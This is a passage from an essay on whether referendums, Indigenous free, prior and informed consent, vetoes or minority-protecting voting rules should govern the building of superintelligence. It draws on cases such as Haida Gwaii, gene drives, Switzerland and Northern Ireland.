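Consent can also be a problem when a community says yes. In 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, owned by the village of Old Massett on the Canadian islands of Haida Gwaii, put about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific. Iron helps plankton grow, and plankton absorb carbon dioxide and feed young salmon. The village hoped to bring back its declining salmon and sell carbon credits. Its partner was the American entrepreneur Russ George.

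Old Massett's council had approved the project, but Oksanen notes that the islands' other Haida council, at Skidegate, had not. Many Haida people thought the approval was given in bad faith and did not represent what most of them wanted. Guujaaw, then president of the Haida Nation, said the villagers thought they were voting for a salmon project and would not have voted for it if anyone had told them about possible harm, which, if true, means their consent was not informed.

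The disagreement was partly about who speaks for a people, a problem that can arise over any mine or pipeline. But putting iron in the ocean raises a further problem, because currents and salmon don't stay near the village that approved the project. Even if every resident of Old Massett had given free and fully informed consent, they could not have accepted the risk on behalf of Skidegate or the other peoples along the coast who fish for salmon.

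Whyte was also reluctant to read the village's approval as an endorsement of geoengineering. The salmon had declined partly because Canada took Haida land and damaged the fish's habitat, and the Haida had been proposing other remedies for generations. A people may accept a risky project because others have ignored the solutions it prefers.

### The rule for gene drives

In 2018 the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity tried to write consent into the rules for gene drives, which spread by themselves. A gene drive is an engineered gene that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, instead of about half. Scientists hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. In an idealised population where carriers always pass on the gene and are as healthy as the rest, the share of unaltered copies is squared each generation, so an altered gene that starts at 1 percent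 exceeds 90 percent after eight generations. A country that released such mosquitoes could not keep them inside its borders.

The parties called on governments to consider releases, including experimental ones, only after assessing the risks, taking measures to manage them, and addressing consent. The consent clause, published on the treaty information site InforMEA, begins with "Where appropriate" and lists three alternatives: "prior and informed consent", "free, prior and informed consent", or "approval and involvement". The clause is satisfied if one of these "is sought or obtained" from "potentially affected indigenous peoples and local communities". Intellectual Property Watch (2018) quotes a final condition, "where applicable in accordance with national circumstances and legislation".

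Each of these phrases makes the clause easier for a government to satisfy. A government can meet "sought or obtained" by asking for approval, even if it is refused. "Approval and involvement" may require less than FPIC, and a state whose laws do not provide for consent can cite "national circumstances". The clause also groups Indigenous peoples with local communities, which UN Indigenous bodies have asked governments to stop doing.

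Its most useful words are "potentially affected", since a gene drive could affect peoples hundreds of miles from where it is released. But the reference to national legislation makes it hard to protect them. If one country releases mosquitoes that reach an Indigenous people in a neighbouring country, the first country's laws will rarely include a procedure for seeking consent from foreigners, and the neighbour's laws do not bind the scientists.

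Jim Thomas of the ETC Group nevertheless praised the decision for controlling gene drives with "simple common sense principles". The decision does apply to research and field trials, so scientists are supposed to consider consent earlier than the SCoPEx team did. Indigenous organisations are still asking for something firmer. In July 2026 the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity (IIFB) called on governments to respect FPIC and take a precautionary approach to synthetic biology, including engineered microbes and corals. One reason, according to IIFB (2026), is that many wild species are sacred to Indigenous peoples and local communities, and nobody knows how engineered organisms will interact with those species.

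In The Arctic Institute's *Sámi Council Resistance to SCoPEX Highlights the Complex Questions Surrounding Geoengineering* (2021), the legal scholar Aaron Cooper asked how to interpret free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) "for matters of global concern". He warned that if FPIC is only a duty to consult, officials can share some information and treat the duty as met. He preferred to give Indigenous peoples some real power over the decision. That is difficult when thousands of peoples share the same sky or the same mosquitoes, because they will not all want the same thing. Letting each people decide about its own territory works for test flights and field trials, but not for a decision that must have the same outcome for everyone.

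### Claims over data, languages and land

Many Indigenous claims about AI concern things that developers want from Indigenous peoples: recordings, languages, traditional knowledge, land and water. These claims therefore resemble the Sami refusal of a flight over Sápmi more than the demand for global consensus.

Miole and Park set out a fairly complete version of these claims in their UN Chronicle article of 3 September 2026, which is a signed opinion piece and not a UN position. They focus on Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern how others collect, own, access, interpret and use data about them, and they want AI policies to make it a legal requirement. They also want Indigenous people to sit on the bodies that set standards and audit AI systems, and to have a say in which kinds of AI are acceptable "in Indigenous contexts". They add that some knowledge should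 never be digitised.

Suppose an Indigenous people lets a developer use its elders' recordings to build a dictionary app. Miole and Park want consent at every stage of a system's life, so the developer would have to ask again before using the same recordings to train a general chatbot, and again before selling the chatbot to a border police force. The people could refuse both later uses even though they had agreed to the dictionary.

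Withdrawing consent would be harder. A developer can delete the elders' recordings, but training on them has already changed millions or billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can simply pick out the changes their recordings caused. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the recordings, which may be very expensive, so in practice consent before training matters much more than a right to withdraw it later.

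Some communities avoid the problem by keeping control themselves. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built its own speech recognition for the Māori language from recordings that speakers contributed. It shares the data only under a licence meant to ensure that Māori benefit. Miole and Park cite a Canadian project at the research institute Mila, in which members of First Nations communities are leading the development of voice technology for Indigenous languages.

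Language data can raise the same difficulty as the iron released off Haida Gwaii. Several communities often share a language, sometimes across national borders. If one of them licenses its recordings to a technology company, the resulting model will work in the language of all of them, including any that refused.

Indigenous claims over land for data centres are more familiar. In January 2025 Chief Sheldon Sunshine of Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation wrote to the premier of Alberta, objecting that the nation had not been consulted about Wonder Valley, an enormous data centre project planned on its traditional territory. His complaint would have been much the same about a gas plant, and Canadian law on consultation applies to both.

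### Indigenous views of superintelligence itself

A developer could respect all these claims and still build superintelligence. Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024) question the idea behind it in *Abundant intelligences*, which describes an Indigenous-led research programme. They write as researchers, not on behalf of any people's government. A definition popular among people who want to build artificial general intelligence treats intelligence as an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This places intelligence in a single, self-contained agent. Lewis et al. think it ignores the relationships with people, land and other beings that come before the agent and make its actions intelligent or foolish. A system could reach its goals very well and still be incompetent at trust, care and community.

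The campaigners' definition of superintelligence has the same weakness, because it assumes that one can list all cognitive tasks and compare scores. Someone who accepts the argument in *Abundant intelligences* might think the question on a superintelligence ballot was the wrong one. Voters in a referendum can usually only say yes or no, but in an FPIC process a people could reply with a different proposal. Lewis and colleagues, for example, propose building AI that is based on Indigenous knowledge and designed to support the communities that use it.

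Their argument doesn't make superintelligence any less dangerous, though. A system that was extremely good at achieving its goals could do great harm whether or not it deserved to be called intelligent. If anything, a powerful system that was bad at care would be more alarming.

### After a national vote

If a country voted to allow superintelligence, any Indigenous right of consent over land or data would remain, just as a law permitting uranium mining does not let a company mine wherever it wants.

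The danger is that a government might then say the public had made superintelligence a national priority, and pass a law to speed up approval for data centres and power lines. Such a law could weaken any consent rights that the constitution does not protect. Officials could also argue that overriding an Indigenous nation's refusal is the lesser evil, because that refusal might hand victory to a hostile country.

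Indigenous peoples would have trouble preventing this through elections. Whyte notes that governments have dismissed consultation policies with a real power of refusal as politically unrealistic, because Indigenous peoples rarely have enough voters to influence national results. In 2023, for example, Australians voted on whether to create the Voice, a body through which Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, less than 4 percent of the population, could have advised parliament. About 60 percent voted against it, even though it would have had no veto.

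Even if the government preserved every consent right, those rights would cover only what the company needed from Indigenous peoples. A nation could keep its river and its recordings and still have to live in a world run by a system it had refused to help build. The Saami Council was in a similar position after 2021, when the balloon flight over Kiruna did not go ahead but research on dimming the sun continued elsewhere.

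The timing of consultation also matters. If the country votes first and the company approaches an Indigenous nation afterwards, the nation can discuss where to put the data centre but not whether the country should allow superintelligence. Whyte's objection to consent after the fact would then apply to the referendum. Under article 19 of the UN Declaration, a government would have to consult Indigenous peoples before it wrote the ballot question if it expected superintelligence to affect them differently from other citizens, for instance through their land or languages.

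## Whether dissenters should have a right to refuse

Consulting people before a vote does not help those who lose it. Suppose a country words its question fairly, informs its voters well, and 60 percent of them approve of building superintelligence. The other 40 percent have had their say, and on most issues that would settle the matter. But some of them believe that the majority has voted to put their lives at risk, and that nobody should be able to do that without their permission.

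### A danger that nobody can leave

The case for a right to refuse starts with how bad the outcome could be. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, reports that Paul Christiano (the OpenAI Foundation board member, not the political philosopher) thinks building AI as fast as possible would make an AI takeover "something like a coin flip". Median forecasts of extinction are much lower, often around 5 percent, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026).

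Even 5 percent is far more risk than people normally let others impose on them. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström argues that the AI companies are gambling with eight billion lives and, unlike the driver, have asked almost none of the people at risk. He accepts that AI has much more to offer than a saving of five minutes.

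The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI their "Faust parameter", and gave his own as 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. People also have very different Faust parameters. One hospital patient can accept an operation that another refuses, but everyone would get the same superintelligence, whatever risk they were willing to accept.

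People can often escape a majority decision they dislike, for example by moving out of a city whose taxes they hate. In "The Costs of Decision-Making", a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock observed that a shopper who dislikes one seller's terms can go to another, but a citizen cannot easily withdraw from the "social contract", although emigration is sometimes possible. In 1748 David Hume had mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying where it rules. He compared it to saying that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Opponents of superintelligence would have nowhere to go. In this respect they are worse off than the five thousand people in the imaginary valley, who would lose their home to the dam but could live somewhere else.

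People who want superintelligence may also be unable to escape a decision they oppose. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the kind of ban that the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think a halt has to cover every country because less cautious ones would otherwise carry on. Under such a ban, a dying patient who hoped superintelligence would lead to a cure could not go abroad for it.

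### Whether other people can accept a risk for you

A claim, as philosophers use the word, is something that other people owe you, and normally only you can waive it. Even if all your neighbours agree that a man may drive across your lawn, he still needs your permission. On this view, a vote does not weaken a dissenter's claim not to face a serious risk of death, however large the majority.

The difficulty with a right to refuse is that almost everything people do puts somebody at risk. Robert Nozick, who based his political philosophy on individual rights, raised this problem for his own theory in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Breaking someone's arm violates her rights, but it is much less clear whether imposing a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking it does. If every such risk violated a right, nobody would be allowed to drive. If people could impose any risk on others as long as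 they paid for the damage afterwards, everyone would live in fear, and nobody could compensate those who died. Nozick found no natural line between the risks that violate rights and those that don't.

In medical ethics, a patient can refuse an operation for any reason. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006) argued in *Informed Consent Out of Context* that attempts to transfer informed consent to engineering, planning and business have failed. In Häggström's summary, giving everyone affected by a large project a veto amounts to prohibiting large projects, but without such a veto some of them cannot opt out. Hansson thinks it is then wrong to call the arrangement informed consent.

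Hansson himself proposes that a person has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk, which can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Delivery vans put a cyclist in some danger, for example, but they also bring her groceries, and she may drive one herself on other days. Superintelligence might pass this test if everyone received the cures it produced and a share of the wealth, but it would fail if a few shareholders took most of the gains. Since the test depends on whether the exposed person benefits, her refusal could still be overridden.

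The philosopher Douglas MacLean asked in *Risk and Consent* (1982) what could replace permission when officials decide about risks to millions of people. Officials might infer consent from the dangers people already accept, such as those of well-paid mining jobs, or ask what reasonable, well-informed people would agree to. Both methods attribute consent to people who never gave it, so they are poor answers to a dissenter who was asked and refused.

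Contractualists try to justify a risk separately to each person. T. M. Scanlon held that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. He compared people's complaints one by one instead of adding them up, so a small benefit to each of nine million people cannot outweigh one person's death. James Lenman applied this approach to risk in *Contractualism and Risk Imposition* (2008). He argued, roughly, that people can justify a risky activity to those it endangers if they take reasonable care to avoid harming anyone. An airline that inspects its planes properly can justify its flights this way, but not if it expects one in ten to crash. According to Scher and colleagues, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent.

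But contractualists also have to consider the patient's complaint. Suppose she has a 95 percent chance of dying within a year, and superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone but would otherwise certainly cure her. Building it would lower her chance of dying by 85 percentage points and raise a healthy dissenter's by about 10. If we compare individual complaints, hers looks much stronger than the dissenter's.

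The dissenter's best reply is that the company would be killing him, whereas she would die of her disease. Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save someone else, which is why a surgeon may not take one man's organs to save five. This is a good reason to give his complaint extra weight, but it is hard to say how much, because the company does not intend to kill anyone.

None of these arguments directly establishes a right of veto. A person can have a claim not to face a serious risk without having the power to decide whether a particular project violates that claim. Pedestrians, for example, have a claim against reckless drivers, but parliaments set speed limits and courts decide who was reckless.

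### What unanimity costs

Buchanan and Tullock gave the standard economic account of why a society might want unanimity and why it usually doesn't require it. In their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagined a person choosing a decision rule for her community and listed two kinds of cost she should consider.

A group member choosing a voting rule has two burdens to weigh. The first is the loss she can expect when others make decisions against her interests. This is very high if any single member can act for the whole group, and it falls as the rule requires more people to agree. At unanimity it is zero, because she would never agree to something that left her worse off. The second is the time and effort needed to reach agreement, which rises slowly at first and then very steeply as the rule approaches unanimity. The best rule minimizes the total of the two.

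The second cost climbs so steeply because of hold-outs. Under majority rule, someone who demands too much for her vote gets nothing, since the others can replace her. Under unanimity they can't, so she may hold out for the entire gain, and so may everyone else. If twenty people each insist on a tenth of the gain, their demands add up to twice what there is to share. Buchanan and Tullock thought the cost might approach infinity in large groups, once one counts the good bargains that people never reach.

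The table uses invented costs to show how the choice of rule depends on what is at stake.

| Share who must agree | Cost of being overruled | Cost of reaching agreement | Total | Total if being overruled costs 10 times as much | Total if it costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 40 | 5 | 45 | 405 | 4,005 |
| 67% | 25 | 9 | 34 | 259 | 2,509 |
| 80% | 14 | 16 | **30** | 156 | 1,416 |
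| 95% | 4 | 45 | 49 | **85** | 445 |
| 100% | 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 | **400** |

For ordinary decisions, this person should choose a threshold of 80 percent. If being overruled could harm her ten times as much, she should want 95 percent, and if it could harm her a hundred times as much, she should want unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock similarly thought people would insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could damage them severely, for example by changing their property rights. Some American towns let the owners of 20 percent of the nearby property block an exception to the zoning rules.

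This argument for a veto over superintelligence is weaker if the project is valuable enough, because failing to agree then does more harm too. If superintelligence would cure most diseases, people would die of those diseases during every year of bargaining. If both kinds of harm are ten times greater, the best threshold goes back to 80 percent.

Unanimity also protects people completely only if it applies to private actions as well as public ones, as Buchanan and Tullock pointed out. The AI companies needed no public decision to start work. If Congress could pass a ban only with every American's agreement, a single shareholder could block it, and opponents of superintelligence would face the danger anyway. They need a right to refuse the technology itself, since a right to refuse new laws could easily make things worse for them.

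### How easily one refusal blocks everyone

Even if each group is unlikely to use its veto, a refusal can become likely when many groups hold one. Suppose 20 groups decide independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them accept is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, which leaves about an 88 percent chance that at least one refuses. To reduce that to 50 percent, each group's chance of refusing would have to fall to about 3.4 percent. If every person on Earth had a veto and only one in a million used it, there would be about 8,000 refusals.

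Real groups do not decide independently, because they read the same reports and watch what their neighbours do. If all 20 always made the same choice, the chance of a refusal would be 10 percent. The true figure is probably between 10 and 88 percent. Developers can also improve their offer after a refusal, as they often have to under free, prior and informed consent (FPIC). But groups that expect a better offer have a reason to refuse the first one.

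A veto held by many groups is a poor way to separate safe projects from dangerous ones. Suppose each of the 20 groups is fairly well informed, and has a 50 percent chance of refusing a dangerous system but only a 10 percent chance of refusing a safe one. Together they will stop the dangerous system in all but about one case in a million, but they will also stop the safe one 88 percent of the time. Opponents of superintelligence may reply that they want frequent blocking. Someone who thinks no superintelligence could ever be safe will not mind this result, but she really wants a permanent ban.

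### People who never agreed to wait

A veto can only block change, so it favours whoever is better off with things as they are. People dying of something that advanced AI might cure can fairly say that nobody asked for their consent to a delay.

Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the fullest case on their behalf in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom, a philosopher, did much to persuade people that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and he still thinks it could. But he argues that building it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and without superintelligence everyone now alive will probably die within decades.

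His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. It counts only the interests of people who already exist and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If the probability of failure is *x*, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* must be below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

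Because superintelligence could be built later, Bostrom also calculates in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* how long to wait while research makes it safer. If the risk starts at 20 percent and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50 percent, the best wait is 9.4 years. The best wait is longer for people who care less about the distant future. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the two waits become 2.6 and 11.3 years.

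In the model without discounting, the best launch time is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the initial risk, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. It follows that the risk remaining at launch is (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), however high it was to begin with. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, this comes to about 19 percent. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by roughly 2 percentage points, but about 2 percent of people would die in the meantime who would otherwise have lived to benefit.

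So even a decision-maker who waits for the ideal moment accepts nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. This figure depends heavily on how many people die during the wait. Forty years of remaining life, spread evenly, means 2.5 percent of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. At that lower rate, the formula gives an acceptable risk of about 6 percent, though the death rate would rise as the people now alive grew older.

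Bostrom's more elaborate models favour reaching human-level AI quickly and then pausing for a few months or years, because researchers can learn most once they have the real system to test. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But the unfinished system may do harm while its developers study it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of when an AI lab should pause, concludes that an extra month of pausing is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger from later development by more than the danger it adds during the pause.

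The paper also explains that a veto would be worst for people who are old, sick, poor or miserable. They should generally want an earlier launch, while people who are young and comfortable lose less by waiting. A veto would let a healthy 30-year-old overrule a dying woman of 80. It might also turn a delay into a permanent ban. Bostrom suggests that the people in charge may always be ones who expect to live for decades and would prefer to wait. By the time they are old, a younger group with the same reasons for delay will have replaced them. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) expects a similar result because investors would lose interest during a pause and be hard to win back.

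Bostrom's calculations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leave out future generations, and he writes that the paper does not support any particular policy. In the discussion under the paper on the forum LessWrong, he added that he would not defend its focus on existing people as the correct view, all things considered.

Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the AI thinkers who have influenced him most, replied angrily in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper contains "not a word about consent". The surgery analogy makes this omission more striking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that medicine lets a single non-expert veto some treatments, even against the will of many others. A surgeon may not operate on a woman who refuses, no matter how many years the operation would probably add to her life.

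Bostrom could answer that building superintelligence is like a single operation on all eight billion people, so individuals cannot opt out. A surgeon would face a similar problem with adult conjoined twins if one would die without an operation that could kill them both, and she begged for it while her sister refused. The surgeon could not respect both wishes, and the rule that each patient decides for herself would not settle what to do. The surgical analogy therefore justifies neither building superintelligence without consent nor giving dissenters a veto.

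A second reply is that a gain in average life expectancy is not enough to justify the harm some people suffer for it. In a footnote, Bostrom says that his figure for the chance of extinction could also stand for the share of humanity that dies. On that reading, launching would raise average life expectancy even if it was certain to kill 96 percent of people, as long as the rest lived for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would think that acceptable, and Bostrom does not say it is.

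Häggström also doubts that people want the deal. He thinks that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would be baffled by the question and would not answer 20 percent or even 1 percent. Many also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom allows for some of this caution. He agrees that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, but adjusting for this reluctance lengthens the optimal delays only moderately. Still, imposing the gamble on people who have refused it, on the grounds that they have misjudged their own interests, would be paternalistic.

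Patients might not need superintelligence, and Bostrom concedes that if less advanced AI or ordinary medicine could slow ageing, the best launch date could be much later. Opponents who want to delay superintelligence therefore have a good reason to fund research into slowing ageing by these other means. Nozick thought that people who forbid a risky activity should compensate the people the ban disadvantages, such as a man with epilepsy who is not allowed to drive. Patients who die during the delay can't be compensated, but neither could anyone else if superintelligence went wrong.

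Häggström rejects a universal veto. He argues that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket prohibition, which "even I might say is a bit much", and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This would leave a large outvoted minority with no right to refuse.

### Three rights of refusal

A right to refuse superintelligence could belong to every individual, to certain groups, or only to groups that would suffer grave harm that others would not. Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) supports some of these versions much more strongly than others.

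| Form of the right | Who could use it | What it inherits from FPIC | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual veto | Anyone | Only the standards of free and informed agreement | It amounts to a ban |
| Group veto | Each recognised people or country | Self-determination and, for some peoples, a remedy for past wrongs | One refusal in many is likely |
| Right limited to grave and unequal harm | A group facing serious harm that others do not | The test of differentiated effects and the sliding scale of harm | It does not cover a danger that everyone shares |

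An individual veto gives dissenters everything they want, and it fits the idea that nobody can waive another person's claims. But it is modeled on medical consent. Under free, prior and informed consent, a single villager cannot stop a pipeline, and none of the usual justifications for the right applies to an individual. One person is not a people with a right to self-determination, and opposing AI does not give her a history of dispossession. Campaigners for this veto should not cite Indigenous consent as a precedent.

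A group veto is closer to FPIC, provided the groups are peoples. Indigenous nations could claim it on grounds of self-determination, and so, more controversially, could the populations of whole countries. Many Indigenous nations could add that outsiders have imposed ruinous decisions on them before. A persistent minority could appeal only to the failures of ordinary democracy, which are a weaker basis for a veto. The scattered 40 percent who lost the referendum would gain nothing unless they belonged to a group that refused. If governments recognised them as a group because they shared an opinion, anyone could get a veto by founding an association. A small country with a veto could also use it to extract money or favours, whatever it thought about the danger.

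The third right is narrower. If superintelligence would probably destroy the language and law of one small people while enriching everyone else, that people would have a right to refuse. A government could override the refusal only by proving to a court that it had a good enough reason. This closely follows the logic of FPIC, in which the need for consent grows with the harm and depends on an effect that others do not feel. *Poma Poma* suggests that other minorities might be able to claim this right too. Few groups would qualify, so one refusal would be much less likely to block everything, and those who refused would have more at stake than bargaining power.

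The great weakness of a veto for affected minorities is that it seems useless against extinction, the danger dissenters fear most, because extinction would kill everyone. Children would still lose more than older people. A 10 percent chance of extinction takes an average of seven years from a child who could otherwise expect to live another 70, and about seven months from an 85-year-old man with six years left. Children also have the most time to wait for a safer system, and they cannot vote. They make up nearly a third of humanity and may have a better claim than any adult to be an affected minority. But they could hardly exercise a veto themselves, and the adults who would have to act for them disagree about superintelligence. Some parents would refuse because of the risk, while others, such as those of a child with an incurable disease, would want it built as soon as possible.

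## Protecting minorities without giving each a veto

A country will overrule some of those parents whatever it decides about superintelligence, but it has options between a bare majority and a veto for everyone. Some voting rules make it harder to outvote a minority. Other protections leave the decision with the majority but limit what it can do to the people it outvotes.

Suppose 100 people vote on whether to allow a superintelligence project. Group A has 80 members, of whom 72 approve. Group B has 20 members, of whom 4 approve. Whether these 76 approvals are enough depends on the voting rule.

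| Rule | What the project needs | What it gets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority approval | 51 of 100 | 76 | Passes |
| Two-thirds supermajority | 67 of 100 | 76 | Passes |
| Four-fifths supermajority | 80 of 100 | 76 | Fails |
| Concurrent majority | 41 in A and 11 in B | 72 and 4 | Fails |
| Northern Ireland's 60/40 test | 60 overall, with 32 in A and 8 in B | 76, with 72 and 4 | Fails |
| Polis measure | No fixed pass mark | 0.18, or 0.20 with smoothing | Low score |

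### Supermajorities

A supermajority rule is the simplest of these protections because it only raises the share of voters who must approve. Under a two-thirds rule, any 34 of the 100 voters can block the project. Group B has only 20 members, so it could not block the project alone.

Supermajority requirements protect whoever prefers things as they are, who may not be the people who need protection. For decades, ending a debate in the US Senate took a two-thirds vote, and southern senators, a minority in the chamber, used this to block bills that would have protected a racial minority from lynching and discrimination. The Senate now needs 60 of its 100 members to end most debates, so a ban on superintelligence would probably need a supermajority there too.

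Dong and colleagues have designed a rule that takes more account of how strongly a minority objects. It divides the number of opponents in a group by the number of people who approve of an option. The group can block the option if this ratio is greater than one minus the share of options that every member prefers to it. If the only options are to build or not to build, opponents all prefer one of the two, so the threshold is one half. They can then block the project only if there are more than half as many of them as supporters, which makes this a two-thirds rule. In the example, 24 opponents against 76 supporters is a ratio of about 0.32, so the project passes.

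With four options, such as building now, waiting five years, allowing only narrow systems and a permanent ban, the same 24 people could block building now by all ranking it last, because their share, 0.32, is more than a quarter. With three options they would narrowly fail, because 0.32 is less than a third. Whoever chooses the options can therefore decide whether the minority has any power.

The researchers tested their rules on real opinions about AI, including 319 cases in which people had ranked four chatbot answers to an ethical question. In 50 of these, at least one answer won majority approval even though a minority could have blocked it under the paper's basic rule. So majorities sometimes approve things that a united minority strongly dislikes, even when the subject is only what a chatbot should write.

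### Calhoun and Lijphart

Under a concurrent majority, a proposal passes only if a majority within each of several groups supports it. The best-known early defence is *A Disquisition on Government*, published posthumously in 1851, by John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and former vice president. Calhoun argued that a majority with control of the government would tax and regulate everyone else for its own benefit. He thought written limits on its power would not help, because the majority would interpret them. He therefore wanted each major interest in society to be able to block the others. He expected this to produce compromise, since the alternative was no government at all, and pointed out that twelve jurors usually agree even though their verdict must be unanimous.

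Calhoun most wanted to protect slavery, which he had called "a positive good". In 1850 enslaved people made up about 58 percent of South Carolina's population. They had the most at stake, but Calhoun's scheme gave them no voice, and their owners would have held the state's veto. His worry about groups that always lose is reasonable and resembles Christiano's concern for persistent minorities, but a veto can protect a group's power over other people as well as its freedom from their control.

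The Dutch-born political scientist Arend Lijphart made the idea more respectable in the late 1960s and 1970s. He wanted to know why the Netherlands was so stable even though Catholics, Protestants and secular Dutch people had separate schools, newspapers and unions. He concluded that divided societies can be democratic if their leaders share power. Under his model, the main groups all sit in the government, share public jobs and money in proportion to their size, and run their own affairs, and each can veto decisions that threaten its vital interests.

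Lijphart knew that vetoes might cause deadlock but thought groups would rarely use them, because a group that blocks too often invites the others to do the same, and because having a veto may make a group feel secure enough not to use it. The evidence since then for his prediction is mixed.

### The Swiss double majority

Switzerland requires two majorities to amend its constitution, one of voters nationwide and one of its cantons, or states. Twenty cantons have one vote each and six have half a vote, so an amendment needs 12 of the 23 votes. The rule dates from 1848 and reassured the Catholic cantons, which had lost a short civil war the year before.

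On 29 November 2020 the Swiss voted on the responsible business initiative, which would have forced multinationals to ensure that they and their suppliers respected human rights and environmental standards. The Local's *World's strictest corporate responsibility plan fails in Swiss vote* (2020) reported that 1,299,173 people, or 50.7 percent, voted yes. But it failed because it won only 8.5 of the 12 cantonal votes it needed, according to LexBlog. A weaker law proposed by parliament took its place, with fines of up to 100,000 francs but no new liability for harm abroad.

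The cantonal majority rarely changes the result. A news report archived by CIMPLE, a research project on misinformation, counted the 2020 vote as the tenth in 637 where the popular and cantonal majorities disagreed. The rule protects territories, not minorities in general. A voter in Uri, a mountain canton of fewer than 40,000 people, has roughly 40 times as much weight in the cantonal count as a voter in Zurich. Most Swiss speak German, and in 2020 the French-speaking cantons of Geneva, Vaud, Neuchâtel and Jura voted yes, as did Italian-speaking Ticino. A rule that is supposed to protect minorities therefore blocked a proposal that much of the country's linguistic minority supported.

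### Northern Ireland's petition of concern

Northern Ireland's parties agreed in 1998 to share power between unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Any 30 members of the Assembly could require cross-community support for a proposal by signing a petition of concern. The proposal then needed either a majority overall and in each bloc, or 60 percent of members overall and at least 40 percent in each bloc.

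The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) had enough seats to trigger this alone. The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* counted 115 petitions between 2011 and 2016. DUP members signed 86 of them, 82 without signatures from any other party. Some petitions stopped the Assembly from punishing its members for misconduct. In November 2015 the Assembly voted 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, but a DUP petition blocked it. A veto meant to protect minorities was used against gay couples in both communities. The British parliament eventually legalised same-sex marriage in Northern Ireland.

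The Assembly continued to pass laws despite the petitions. The lawyer Alex Schwartz found that it had passed 86 between 2007 and his study in 2014, compared with 101 in the Scottish Parliament, which has no such veto. He objected more to the subjects of the petitions than to their number.

The *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Act 2022* (2022) tightened the procedure. The 30 signatures can no longer all come from one party. Members have to wait 14 days and then confirm the petition, again with 30 signatures. They cannot use a petition to block sanctions for misconduct or the first vote on the general principles of a bill. The reform was also supposed to exclude motions with no legal effect, but in January 2026 the Assembly had still not adopted the necessary rules, according to *O’Toole* (2026), a statement by the SDLP, a nationalist opposition party. A petition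 had just been used on a non-binding motion about observer status in the European Union.

The law's effect is hard to judge. Lewis (2022), in *Statement on the Petition of Concern Mechanism for the Northern Ireland Assembly*, told the British parliament that nobody had used a petition since the Assembly returned in January 2020, which was before the reform took effect. An election in 2017 had already left the DUP with 28 seats, too few to file a petition alone. Some of the blocking may also have moved to the government, where ministers have a separate veto. The human rights group CAJ noted in *Written evidence NI Ministers Elections and PoC Bill June 21* (2021) that DUP ministers had used this veto as often early in the new term as in the whole of 2011–2016. Parties can also shut down the whole government by leaving it, as Sinn Féin did in 2017 and the DUP did in 2022, each time for about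 two years or more.

Requiring a second party to support a veto does not ensure that the other community shares the concern, or that the issue has anything to do with community. *Unionists have begun to think of themselves as a minority* (Emerson, 2026) describes how three unionist parties together blocked a plan last June to raise the age of criminal responsibility, an issue on which the minority most affected was children.

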